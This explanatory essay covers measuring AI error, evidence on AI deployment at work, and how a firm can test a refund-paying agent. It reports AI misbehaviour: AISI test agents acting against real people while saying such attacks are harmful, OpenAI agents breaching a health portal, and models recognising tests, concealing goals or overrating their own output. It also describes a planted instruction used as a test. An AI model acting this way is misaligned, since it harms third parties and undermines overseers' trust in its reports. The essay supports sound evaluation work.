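Asking a model again can help with an occasional mistake, but not with one it makes every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. They did the research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, motivated by the AI safety question of whether a very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving like a "hot mess" with no consistent aim.

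They start from a standard formula in statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. *Error incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from the scatter:

$$\text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

To apply this to a multiple-choice question, we can write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If there are four options and A is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0).

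A model that always picks B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared distance from this average to the right answer is 1² + 1² = 2, so the squared bias is 2. Its answers never differ, so the variance is 0 and the error incoherence is 0/2 = 0.

A model that picks A half the time and B half the time has an average answer of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The squared bias is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Each answer is also at a squared distance of 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.5. The total error is 1, and the error incoherence is 0.5.

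If the model only ever picks A or B, and picks A with probability $p$, the variance is $2p(1-p)$ and the error is $2(1-p)$. Dividing one by the other leaves simply $p$:

| Share of runs that are right | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.99 |

In this simple case, error incoherence is the chance that a failed attempt would succeed if repeated. It therefore describes what a model's errors are like, not how many there are. The model in the last row of the table is almost always right, yet it has the highest error incoherence.

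Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of the formula based on the logarithms of the probabilities, but they found similar patterns with squared error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included graduate-level science, general knowledge, software repair, and questions about the models' attitudes to topics such as their own survival. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variation in those answers comes from the prompt rather than from sampling.

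Their clearest finding is that error incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning. A model's errors were more random on questions that it reasoned about for longer on average. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at that question's median reasoning length. The longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer ones were considerably more random. In software repair, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

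The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed equally random or became more so, but the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger transformers had less consistent error (bias) and less inconsistent error (variance), but their bias shrank much faster.

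Telling a model to reason for longer made it more accurate, and made the errors of every model except Sonnet 4 slightly less random. With a higher limit, the model can reason for longer on every attempt, and Hägele and colleagues think it then corrects more of its mistakes. This doesn't contradict the finding about length, which compares attempts made under the same limit. There, one attempt may run longer than another because the model ran into trouble.

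Averaging several answers worked better. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. For the model that is split evenly between A and B, averaging five answers would reduce the variance from 0.5 to 0.1, the total error from 1 to 0.6, and the error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.17. More answers could not bring the error below 0.5, because averaging does not reduce bias. Averaging is also impractical for many agents, because actions such as sending a refund cannot be averaged.

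### The dispute over "incoherence"

The paper drew heavy criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence", which ordinarily describes someone who is confused or works against their own aims. Critics pointed out that the paper's measure has little to do with this. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, and a model that errs once in a million attempts could count as highly incoherent. A measure based on variation might also treat a skilled poker player's deliberate changes in play as noise.

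Critics also thought the paper drew overly strong conclusions from its results about model size. They argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the comparisons. They also argued that a small model that consistently gets a chemistry question wrong lacks the ability to answer it, which is no evidence about whether a far more capable AI would pursue a harmful goal.

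Another criticism is that the finding about reasoning length could reflect the questions rather than the models, even though comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can be made for almost any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers whichever model wrote them. The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers didn't control the length of each attempt. The result still shows that long attempts and varied errors go together, which is useful to a tester whatever the cause.

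Some critics called that result trivial because, they argued, harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are random. But a hard question with a tempting wrong option could draw the same wrong answer every time, which would lower the error incoherence, and the models mostly didn't behave that way.

The researchers accepted some of the criticism. One of them agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and that the paper had studied only whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts. Another apologised for sloppy parts of the summary on Anthropic's website. In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use the narrower term "error incoherence" and report "an inconsistent relationship between model intelligence and error incoherence". The paper still emphasises that, in several settings, larger models are more incoherent.

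But they defended the main idea, arguing that companies are working hard to reduce the total number of errors but not to change the mix of random and consistent ones, so it is reasonable to study how that mix changes as models improve. They also argued that an AI secretly pursuing a bad goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted result. They still conclude in their summary that future failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

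That argument works only if the tests give the AI a chance to pursue its goal. An AI that hides its intentions would answer science questions and fix software as well as it could, and its remaining mistakes on those tasks might be entirely random. The study gives fairly good evidence about how reasoning models from 2025 fail at tasks they are trying to do, but very little about whether a more capable model would try to do something else.

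## Evidence from work and deployment

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the tasks and usually knew the right answers. At work, someone has to decide which tasks to give a model, and often nobody knows the right answer until much later.

### Consultants with GPT-4

In a 2023 field experiment described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to prompt it.

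Some of the consultants did 18 tasks about inventing and launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. The others had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The right choice depended on details in interview notes, which were easy to miss for anyone who relied on the accompanying spreadsheet. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. Graders still rated recommendations written with GPT-4 more highly, whether or not the recommendation named the right brand.

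Because access to GPT-4 was assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the model caused both the gains and the losses. The study doesn't show how common such losses were in ordinary consulting, because the researchers designed the brand problem to be hard for GPT-4. The scores are also out of date, and a current model might well find the details in the notes. But the consultants' difficulty in predicting the model's mistakes remains. Both assignments looked like normal consulting work, and there was no sign in the brand problem that the model would get it wrong.

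In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested whether people can tell if AI is helping them. They had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on software projects the programmers knew well, and a random draw decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The sample was small and the tools are out of date, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current agents. The misjudgement matters more, because a company that asks its staff whether AI saves them time may still get a wrong answer.

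### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can do a whole paid job by itself. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

In one project, the client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with its stone changed to a different cut. The judging works like this:

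1. The agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version.
2. Three people independently compare it with the freelancer's version, for 11 minutes on average.
3. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as work at least as good as the freelancer's.
4. The majority verdict counts.

The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. It has risen quickly:

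| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

In 2025 many failures were crude. Evaluators found 17.6% of the deliverables corrupted and 35.7% incomplete, including eight-second videos where the client wanted eight minutes. By July the faults were often subtler. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work.

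Some of the improvement comes from changes to the agents' set-up. At launch, agents could spend at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. They also had a critic, a separate agent that reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because the working agents overrated their own output. But the model matters too, because Opus 4.8 had much the same set-up in July and scored only 8.3%.

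The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy to reach in 2025 because nearly everything failed. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. The best agent now passes about two projects in five, so many more verdicts are probably close.

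A model can't yet replace the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match people's overall acceptance rate for four earlier agents. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8 the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could still help someone choose between two of them.

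The index also adds to the evidence that people can't easily guess what a model can do. METR's time horizons depend on models succeeding less often at tasks that take people longer. On the freelance projects, success didn't fall with human time. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

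These results come from real commissions, so they are more relevant to business than most benchmarks. But the collection leaves out work that requires talking with a client or working in a team. The evaluators can also compare each deliverable with a finished professional version, which a client never has. A client who used Fable 5.2 for these projects would have to reject almost three in five deliverables and find the faults without that comparison.

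### A pre-election audit of chatbots

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI products questions about voting and candidates. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes how the researchers took popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to each product verbatim. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races.

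In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were partly outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers had such faults, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If every product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall figure therefore describes few of the products well.

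NPR publicised the results in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), and Anthropic objected. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the company said the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers there against those on the website and found them comparable.

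Two companies made the same argument to journalists in 2024, after an earlier election test. They said the developer interface didn't reflect their consumer products, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. The objection is reasonable if the question is what voters see, but it is weaker for a business that builds its own service on the developer interface, because its customers will get that version.

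Other audits from the same autumn produced quite different error rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. An audit that counts omissions will find more faults than one that counts only false statements, and a whole voter guide has more room for mistakes than a single answer. Each rate therefore applies only to the questions and definition of error used in that audit.

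### Incident lists have no denominator

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Such cases show that a behaviour can happen outside a designed experiment, and often how it happened. They don't show how often it happens, because nobody outside the company knows whether the 19 cases came from 10,000 runs or a billion.

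A list of published incidents also can't show which company's agents behave better. Suppose one company's agents misbehave once in 10,000 runs. In a million runs they cause 100 incidents, and the company notices and publishes half of them. Another company's agents misbehave once in 100,000 runs, but they do 50 million runs, and the company notices and publishes every incident. The second company's list has 500 entries and the first company's has 50, although the second company's agents misbehave a tenth as often.

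Delays also distort the lists. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health-data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

During a routine AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though AISI believes that no harm resulted. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's count of 19 such instances across 122 attempts. This means that about 16% of attempts involved such action, or fewer if some attempts produced several instances.

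Even this rate applies only to the test's unusual conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. According to Cyber Daily, the tasks were also set up wrongly and had no apparent solution, which AISI thinks pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

AISI later replayed the scenario with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. What a model says about its principles is therefore weak evidence of how it will act as an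 agent.

### Under test and in use

A model may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They scored how well the answers separated the two, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

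Good conduct is harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, even though recognising a test may not change what it does. In AISI's replay, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often wrote that they were being tested. They may have been better behaved, or they may have held back because they suspected a test. Comparing the attempts that mention a test with those that don't would help only partly, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

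Tools and permissions also differ between tests and real use. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a graphical desktop. The difference is only two projects, so it could easily be chance. AISI's incident shows the effect of permissions more clearly, because an agent without internet access couldn't have reached anyone outside the test. If a business tests an agent without email access and then grants that access, the test results don't show how the agent will use email.

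Real users also ask for things in ways that testers didn't try. The election audit compared answers to the same voting questions in English and Spanish in three states. The products refused, produced an error or gave no answer 14% of the time in English and 32% in Spanish. Testing only in English would have underestimated the rate for Spanish speakers by more than half.

Bot Mutiny reports that when NPR's journalists asked five chatbots whom to vote for, all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was in a hurry, four of them gave lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic said requests for voting advice make up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Anthropic's figure helps estimate how many people the problem affects, but the refusals are no more dependable for those who do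 ask.

Finally, the product may change after the test. The clearest measurement of this, though old, is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which gave two versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether a number is prime. The March 2023 version answered 84% correctly and the June version 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to write out its steps. An update that seemed unrelated to arithmetic could therefore still make the model worse at it.

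The election audit found a more recent change in the sources chatbots cited. Over the whole study, they cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media, Gardner reports. A product update or changes on the web as the election approached could explain the shift. Anthropic and Microsoft also told NPR that they had improved how their chatbots respond to election questions. The audit's error rates for Claude and Copilot may therefore have been out of date by the time most voters could read them.

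## How to test a model before business use

A published score rarely predicts how often a model will fail at a particular firm's work, so a firm has to measure this itself before relying on a model. For example, a hypothetical chain of garden centres pays its suppliers less when goods arrive late or damaged, and suppliers who disagree with a deduction ask for a refund. Each year the chain gets 20,000 requests for up to €1,000, averaging €400, and a few for larger amounts. Clerks decide them all. The chain is considering an agent that would read each request, look up the order, the delivery record and any earlier refunds, and then pay the refund, refuse it or pass the request to a clerk.

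### What each mistake costs

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability means little until someone has defined failure and the conditions of use. They count wrong answers, unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures. They count it as a success when a system that can't support a conclusion passes the case to a person. By that standard, an agent that passed every case to a person would never fail, so the firm also has to count the cost of that person's time.

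At the garden chain, a wrongly paid refund costs €400 on average, because suppliers rarely send the money back. A wrongly refused refund costs about €50, because the supplier complains and a clerk corrects the mistake. Each decision by a clerk costs €10, so handling the 20,000 requests now costs €200,000 a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume clerks are always right, though a real test should check them too.

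If $p$ is the chance that the agent is wrong, $L$ the cost of the mistake and $r$ the cost of a clerk's check, the check is worth paying for when

$$p \times L > r$$

That means a chance of error above 2.5% for a €400 payment, 20% for a refusal and 0.1% for a €10,000 payment. The chain could confirm an error rate as low as 0.1% only with about 3,000 test cases and no failures, so clerks still handle requests above €1,000.

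Some mistakes, such as sending money to a fraudster's bank account, are too serious to weigh this way. The chain doesn't give the agent permission to change bank details, and requests to change them go straight to the accounts department. Pan and colleagues recommend controls of this kind, which work whatever the model outputs.

### Collecting the cases

The chain draws 600 requests at random from the past year and adds 100 rare or awkward ones. Some of the original decisions were wrong, so two clerks independently decide the right result for each request, and a manager settles disagreements.

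The chain uses the random cases to estimate the agent's failure rate and the awkward ones to find faults. It scores the two sets separately because including the awkward cases in the estimate would make the agent look worse than it is.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of office agents, has good examples of awkward cases to test. In one task, the agent must match six supplier invoices against orders and delivery records and post only those that match. In one variation, a delivery record changes when the agent first opens it, because someone has corrected it to account for rejected goods. In another, the accounting system replies only "submitted" to the first posting, so the agent has to check the ledger to find out what happened. The scoring also depends on which invoices were posted, so an agent gains nothing by merely reporting success. Another task includes an expense claim that the company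 has already paid, which the agent must leave alone.

The garden chain copies all of these and adds an attachment with a hidden instruction for the agent to approve the refund. The chain can't tell from last year's records how often such tricks will occur, because suppliers may try them only after learning that software makes the decision.

### How many cases are enough

If an agent failed on 1% of requests, the chance that 300 independent requests would all go well is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. So if the chain sees no failures in 300 cases, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases:

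| Independent cases, no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single failure in 300 cases raises the limit to 1.6%.

Running 100 cases five times doesn't give 500 independent cases. Suppose 3% of requests involve a foreign currency and the agent always gets those wrong. A random sample of 100 requests has a 4.8% chance of containing none of them, and if it contains none, the chain can't add any by rerunning the same sample. With 500 different requests, the chance of missing them all is about one in four million. Even different requests may not be independent if most come from a few suppliers who use the same form.

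Repeated runs still help to distinguish requests the agent consistently gets wrong from those it gets wrong only on some runs. The chain can send the consistent failures, such as the foreign-currency requests, straight to a clerk. It therefore runs each case five times but uses only the first run to estimate the failure rate, because the agent will decide each real request once.

### Keeping the test secret

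If a model saw a test's questions in training, its score partly reflects memory, a problem called *benchmark contamination*. Outside testers of commercial models have long faced a dilemma, because either they must send their questions to the developer or the developer must hand over the model.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running the model and the questions inside a sealed part of a cloud server that neither side can look into. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with unreleased questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The testers couldn't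 see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. OpenMined, which made the software, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, but only on an old public model and public data.

The announcement gives no scores, so it is evidence that the method works, but not of how good the model is. The model is also small and far from Google's newest. The sealed server belonged to Google's own cloud service, so the testers still had to trust that service's guarantees. NIST, the American standards agency, has started a programme that also tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Tests like these should make published scores more believable, but a genomics score is of little use to a business in another field, such as a garden centre.

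The chain's own records were never public, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them. The chain should still check whether its contract lets the AI supplier keep or train on what it sends. The chain's own staff are more likely to contaminate the test. If they adjust the prompt until the agent passes the test cases, it may still do no better on others. The chain therefore withholds 400 of its 600 random cases from staff until a final test. Staff can use the other 200 and the 100 awkward cases as much as they like.

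### Testing the whole system

A model may fail to find a delivery record even if it can read one perfectly. So the chain has to test the model together with its prompt, tools and data, in a copy of the payment system that can't send real money.

Small failure rates add up over many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps to handle a request and each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, it completes $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, of requests. To complete 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. But real steps are rarely independent. If the same 2% of requests failed at every step because their attachments were unreadable, the agent would complete 98%. It could also notice a mistake and fix it later. Only a test of complete requests shows how many the agent actually completes.

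A system can also look safer than it is when its parts tend to fail together. Suppose the chain adds two AI checkers that each miss 10% of mistakes. Only 1% of mistakes would get past both if the checkers missed them independently, but 10% would if they missed the same ones. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents running on the same model tend to fail together, so a second copy of the model is a weaker safeguard than an independent checker would be.

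The test should also compare the agent with a simple program that follows fixed rules. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) compares such a program with a single agent and a team of agents. In the first run, the program issued 24 outputs, the single agent 14 and the team 7. In a revised run, all three issued 24 and followed the requirements equally well. For 42 assignments, model charges were zero for the program, $2.13 for the single agent and $5.63 for the team. These figures exclude the staff time needed to write the rules, which could easily cost more than the model charges, but an agent that can't beat a simple program at the task isn't worth the extra risk.

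### The supplier-invoice trial

The most expensive model isn't always the best choice either. Teo, in *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, describes a trial in an article that the World Economic Forum published in August 2026. Teo and a co-author did the research for a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a company that processes more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. They built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors and resolves them or passes them to a person. They then ran four combinations of models on the same 44 test invoices. Teo gives success rates for three:

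| Combination | Resolved without human help |
|---|---|
| Strongest reasoning model, premium document reader | 91% |
| Budget models | 95% |
| Mid-priced models | 100% |

All the failures occurred in identifying duplicate invoices, which meant weighing five competing rules at once. The strongest model hedged on borderline matches that a more limited model flagged. Teo thinks the strongest model deliberated too much, which is plausible, but the trial compared whole combinations of models, so it can't isolate the cause.

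The fourth combination kept the strongest reasoning model but used a cheaper document reader. It needed about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model first had to clean up messier text. The researchers also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor could send work back. The supervised version resolved the same invoices but was slower and used more computation.

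The percentages correspond to 40, 42 and 44 invoices, so the best and worst combinations differ by four. If the two were equally good and each failure was equally likely to occur with either, all four failures would occur with the same combination in one trial out of eight. Comparing the best and worst of several combinations makes such a gap even more likely. Even a perfect score on 44 invoices is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6.6%. The measure also penalises a model for passing a doubtful invoice to a person, although the company may want it to do that. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and that the invoices had clearly defined errors, so the supervisor might be useful on more ambiguous ones.

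The trial is a good reason to test several combinations before paying for the top one, but it doesn't show that cheaper models are better at invoices. The source of the test cases also matters. According to the company's own records, one regional division processes 97% of invoices without human help and another only 67%, because of complications such as suppliers with several bank accounts. A test based on the first division would have been a poor guide to the second.

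### Changing the conditions

The garden chain next varies its 200 practice cases in the three ways Rabanser and colleagues used in their reliability tests. Under normal conditions, the agent decides 188 of them correctly.

When staff reword the requests without changing their meaning, the agent gets 186 right. When the delivery records use another date format, it gets only 161 right, because it reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April and refuses requests as too late. Staff then make the delivery records unavailable, so the agent should pass every request to a clerk, but it still pays 14 refunds.

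It is safer for the chain to change the software around the model than to add a line to the prompt about each problem. One small program converts all dates to a single format, and another blocks any payment without a delivery record. Staff also test what happens when the payment system sends the money but times out before confirming it. An agent that tries again would pay twice, so the payment system must recognise and reject a repeated request.

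### When a person should check

After each decision, the agent states how confident it is. The chain wants to send low-confidence decisions to a clerk, which works only if confidence is lower when the agent is wrong. Staff use the practice cases to pick a confidence cut-off, then apply it unchanged to the 400 locked cases. If they picked and judged the cut-off on the same cases, it would look better than it is.

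In the final test, the agent proposes to pay 250 refunds, refuse 120 and pass 30 requests to a clerk. Ten of the 250 proposed payments are wrong. The agent's confidence is below the cut-off on 50 of these payments, including nine of the ten mistakes.

The expected loss is

$$\text{loss} = R\,r + (E-C)\,L$$

where $R$ is the number of payments that clerks check, $E$ is the number of mistakes and $C$ the number the clerks catch. The table scales the result up to 1,000 payments, 40 of them wrong, and compares it with what would happen if confidence were less informative:

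| What clerks check | Cost of checks | Mistakes left | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | 40 | €16,000 | €16,000 |
| Everything | €10,000 | 0 | €0 | €10,000 |
| 200 least confident, containing 36 mistakes | €2,000 | 4 | €1,600 | €3,600 |
| 200 least confident, containing 8 mistakes | €2,000 | 32 | €12,800 | €14,800 |
| 200 least confident, containing 2 mistakes | €2,000 | 38 | €15,200 | €17,200 |

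With good discrimination, the checks cut the loss by more than three-quarters. In the fourth row, confidence is unrelated to mistakes, so the clerks might as well check 200 payments at random. Each check then saves €16 on average (4% of €400) and costs €10, so the chain should check every payment. In the last row, the agent is most confident when it is wrong, and checking nothing would have been cheaper.

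Clerks also have to check carefully before they approve. If they caught only 27 of the 36 mistakes in the third row, the total would double to €7,200.

If stated confidence turns out to be useless, the chain can have the agent decide each request three times before it pays anything, and send the request to a clerk if the decisions differ. A mistake that the agent makes on 20% of runs would have only a 4% chance of recurring on both extra runs, but a mistake it makes every time would still get through.

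### From test result to decision

Of the 200 payments above the cut-off, one was wrong. The best estimate of the failure rate is therefore 0.5%, with an upper limit of 2.35%, just below the 2.5% at which it would pay to check a €400 refund. Six of the 120 refusals were wrong, or 5%. That is well below the 20% at which checking a refusal would pay, so the agent can refuse requests automatically, as long as suppliers can appeal to a clerk. Over a year, the results imply:

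| | Requests | Wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid automatically | 10,000 | 50 | €20,000 |
| Refused automatically | 6,000 | 300 | €15,000 |
| Decided by a clerk | 4,000 | 0 | €40,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 350 | €75,000 |

Using clerks without the agent costs €200,000. If both failure rates were at their upper limits, the total with the agent would be about €164,000, so it would still save money. The least reliable figure is probably the €50 cost of a wrong refusal. If 300 wrong refusals a year drove suppliers away and the true cost was €300 each, a clerk should check every refusal.

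Based on these numbers, the chain decides to introduce the agent in stages. For the first month, the agent only recommends and the clerks decide, which gives about 1,700 new comparisons. After that, the agent pays refunds of up to €400 by itself. Checking a €1,000 refund is worthwhile if the failure rate is above 1%, so the chain raises the limit to €1,000 only after clerks have checked about 475 randomly chosen automatic payments and found at most one mistake.

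Those random checks have to continue. Suppliers complain about wrong refusals, but few will complain about money they shouldn't have received, so a count of complaints would miss the more expensive mistakes.

Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Suppose a new model corrects 12 of the old one's mistakes but makes 9 new ones. There are 3 fewer mistakes overall, but staff should examine the 9 new ones, which may have something in common. They also have to set the confidence cut-off again, because the new model may give a 90% confidence score in different circumstances.

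### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the *provider* of an AI system, who develops it or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it at work. Most of the demanding duties apply to *high-risk* systems, whose providers must prepare technical documentation, run a quality management system and have the product assessed against the Act's requirements.

The deployer's duties are lighter. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the legal text, under which a business that deploys a high-risk system must:

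- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it may pose a serious enough risk;
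- tell employees, and in many cases the people affected by its decisions, that it is in use.

Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to run its own accuracy test or reach a particular success rate. But a business that has never measured its system's failures will find it hard to monitor them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. A business needs a named reviewer, a defined trigger for stepping in and a record of what happened, all of which the garden chain's procedure would provide.

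The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

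Other duties already apply. From February 2025, deployers of any AI system had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The new regulation requires them only to take measures that support that understanding. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act's transparency rules, which cover chatbots and deepfakes, have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026.

A refund agent that deals with companies is probably not high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the sensitive areas, which include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. But if the chain used the same agent to rate its clerks' performance, the agent could come under the rules on employment.

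American guidance is voluntary and still in draft. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), open for comment until October, offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests. Pan and colleagues summarise the stages as setting objectives, building tests that suit the context, taking the measurements and questioning the evidence. An earlier draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers automated tests of language models and agents. Under either draft, a firm still has to decide for itself how many wrong refunds it can accept.

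### Is all this worth the cost?

The garden chain's test seems worth the money, though many managers will object that such tests cost too much and that a new model will make the results obsolete within months. Two clerks work on each of the 700 cases, at €10 per clerk per case, for a total of €14,000. Running every case five times costs another €700, at 20 cents a run. Staff time for fixing problems could well cost more than both. But the agent is expected to save about €120,000 a year, and without the test the chain wouldn't have found the misread dates or known which payments to check.

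A new model does make the old test results out of date, but the chain can reuse the cases. It already has the requests and the right answers, so for each new model it pays €700 for the runs and needs some staff time to look at what changed. Six new models a year would cost €4,200 in runs. The clerks' random checks also supply fresh cases with known answers, which can replace locked cases that staff have seen too often.

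Teo cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will scrap more than 40% of agent projects by 2027, partly because of rising costs and unclear value. A forecast is weak evidence. Testing wouldn't save a project that had no value, but it would let the company find that out before paying for the full system.

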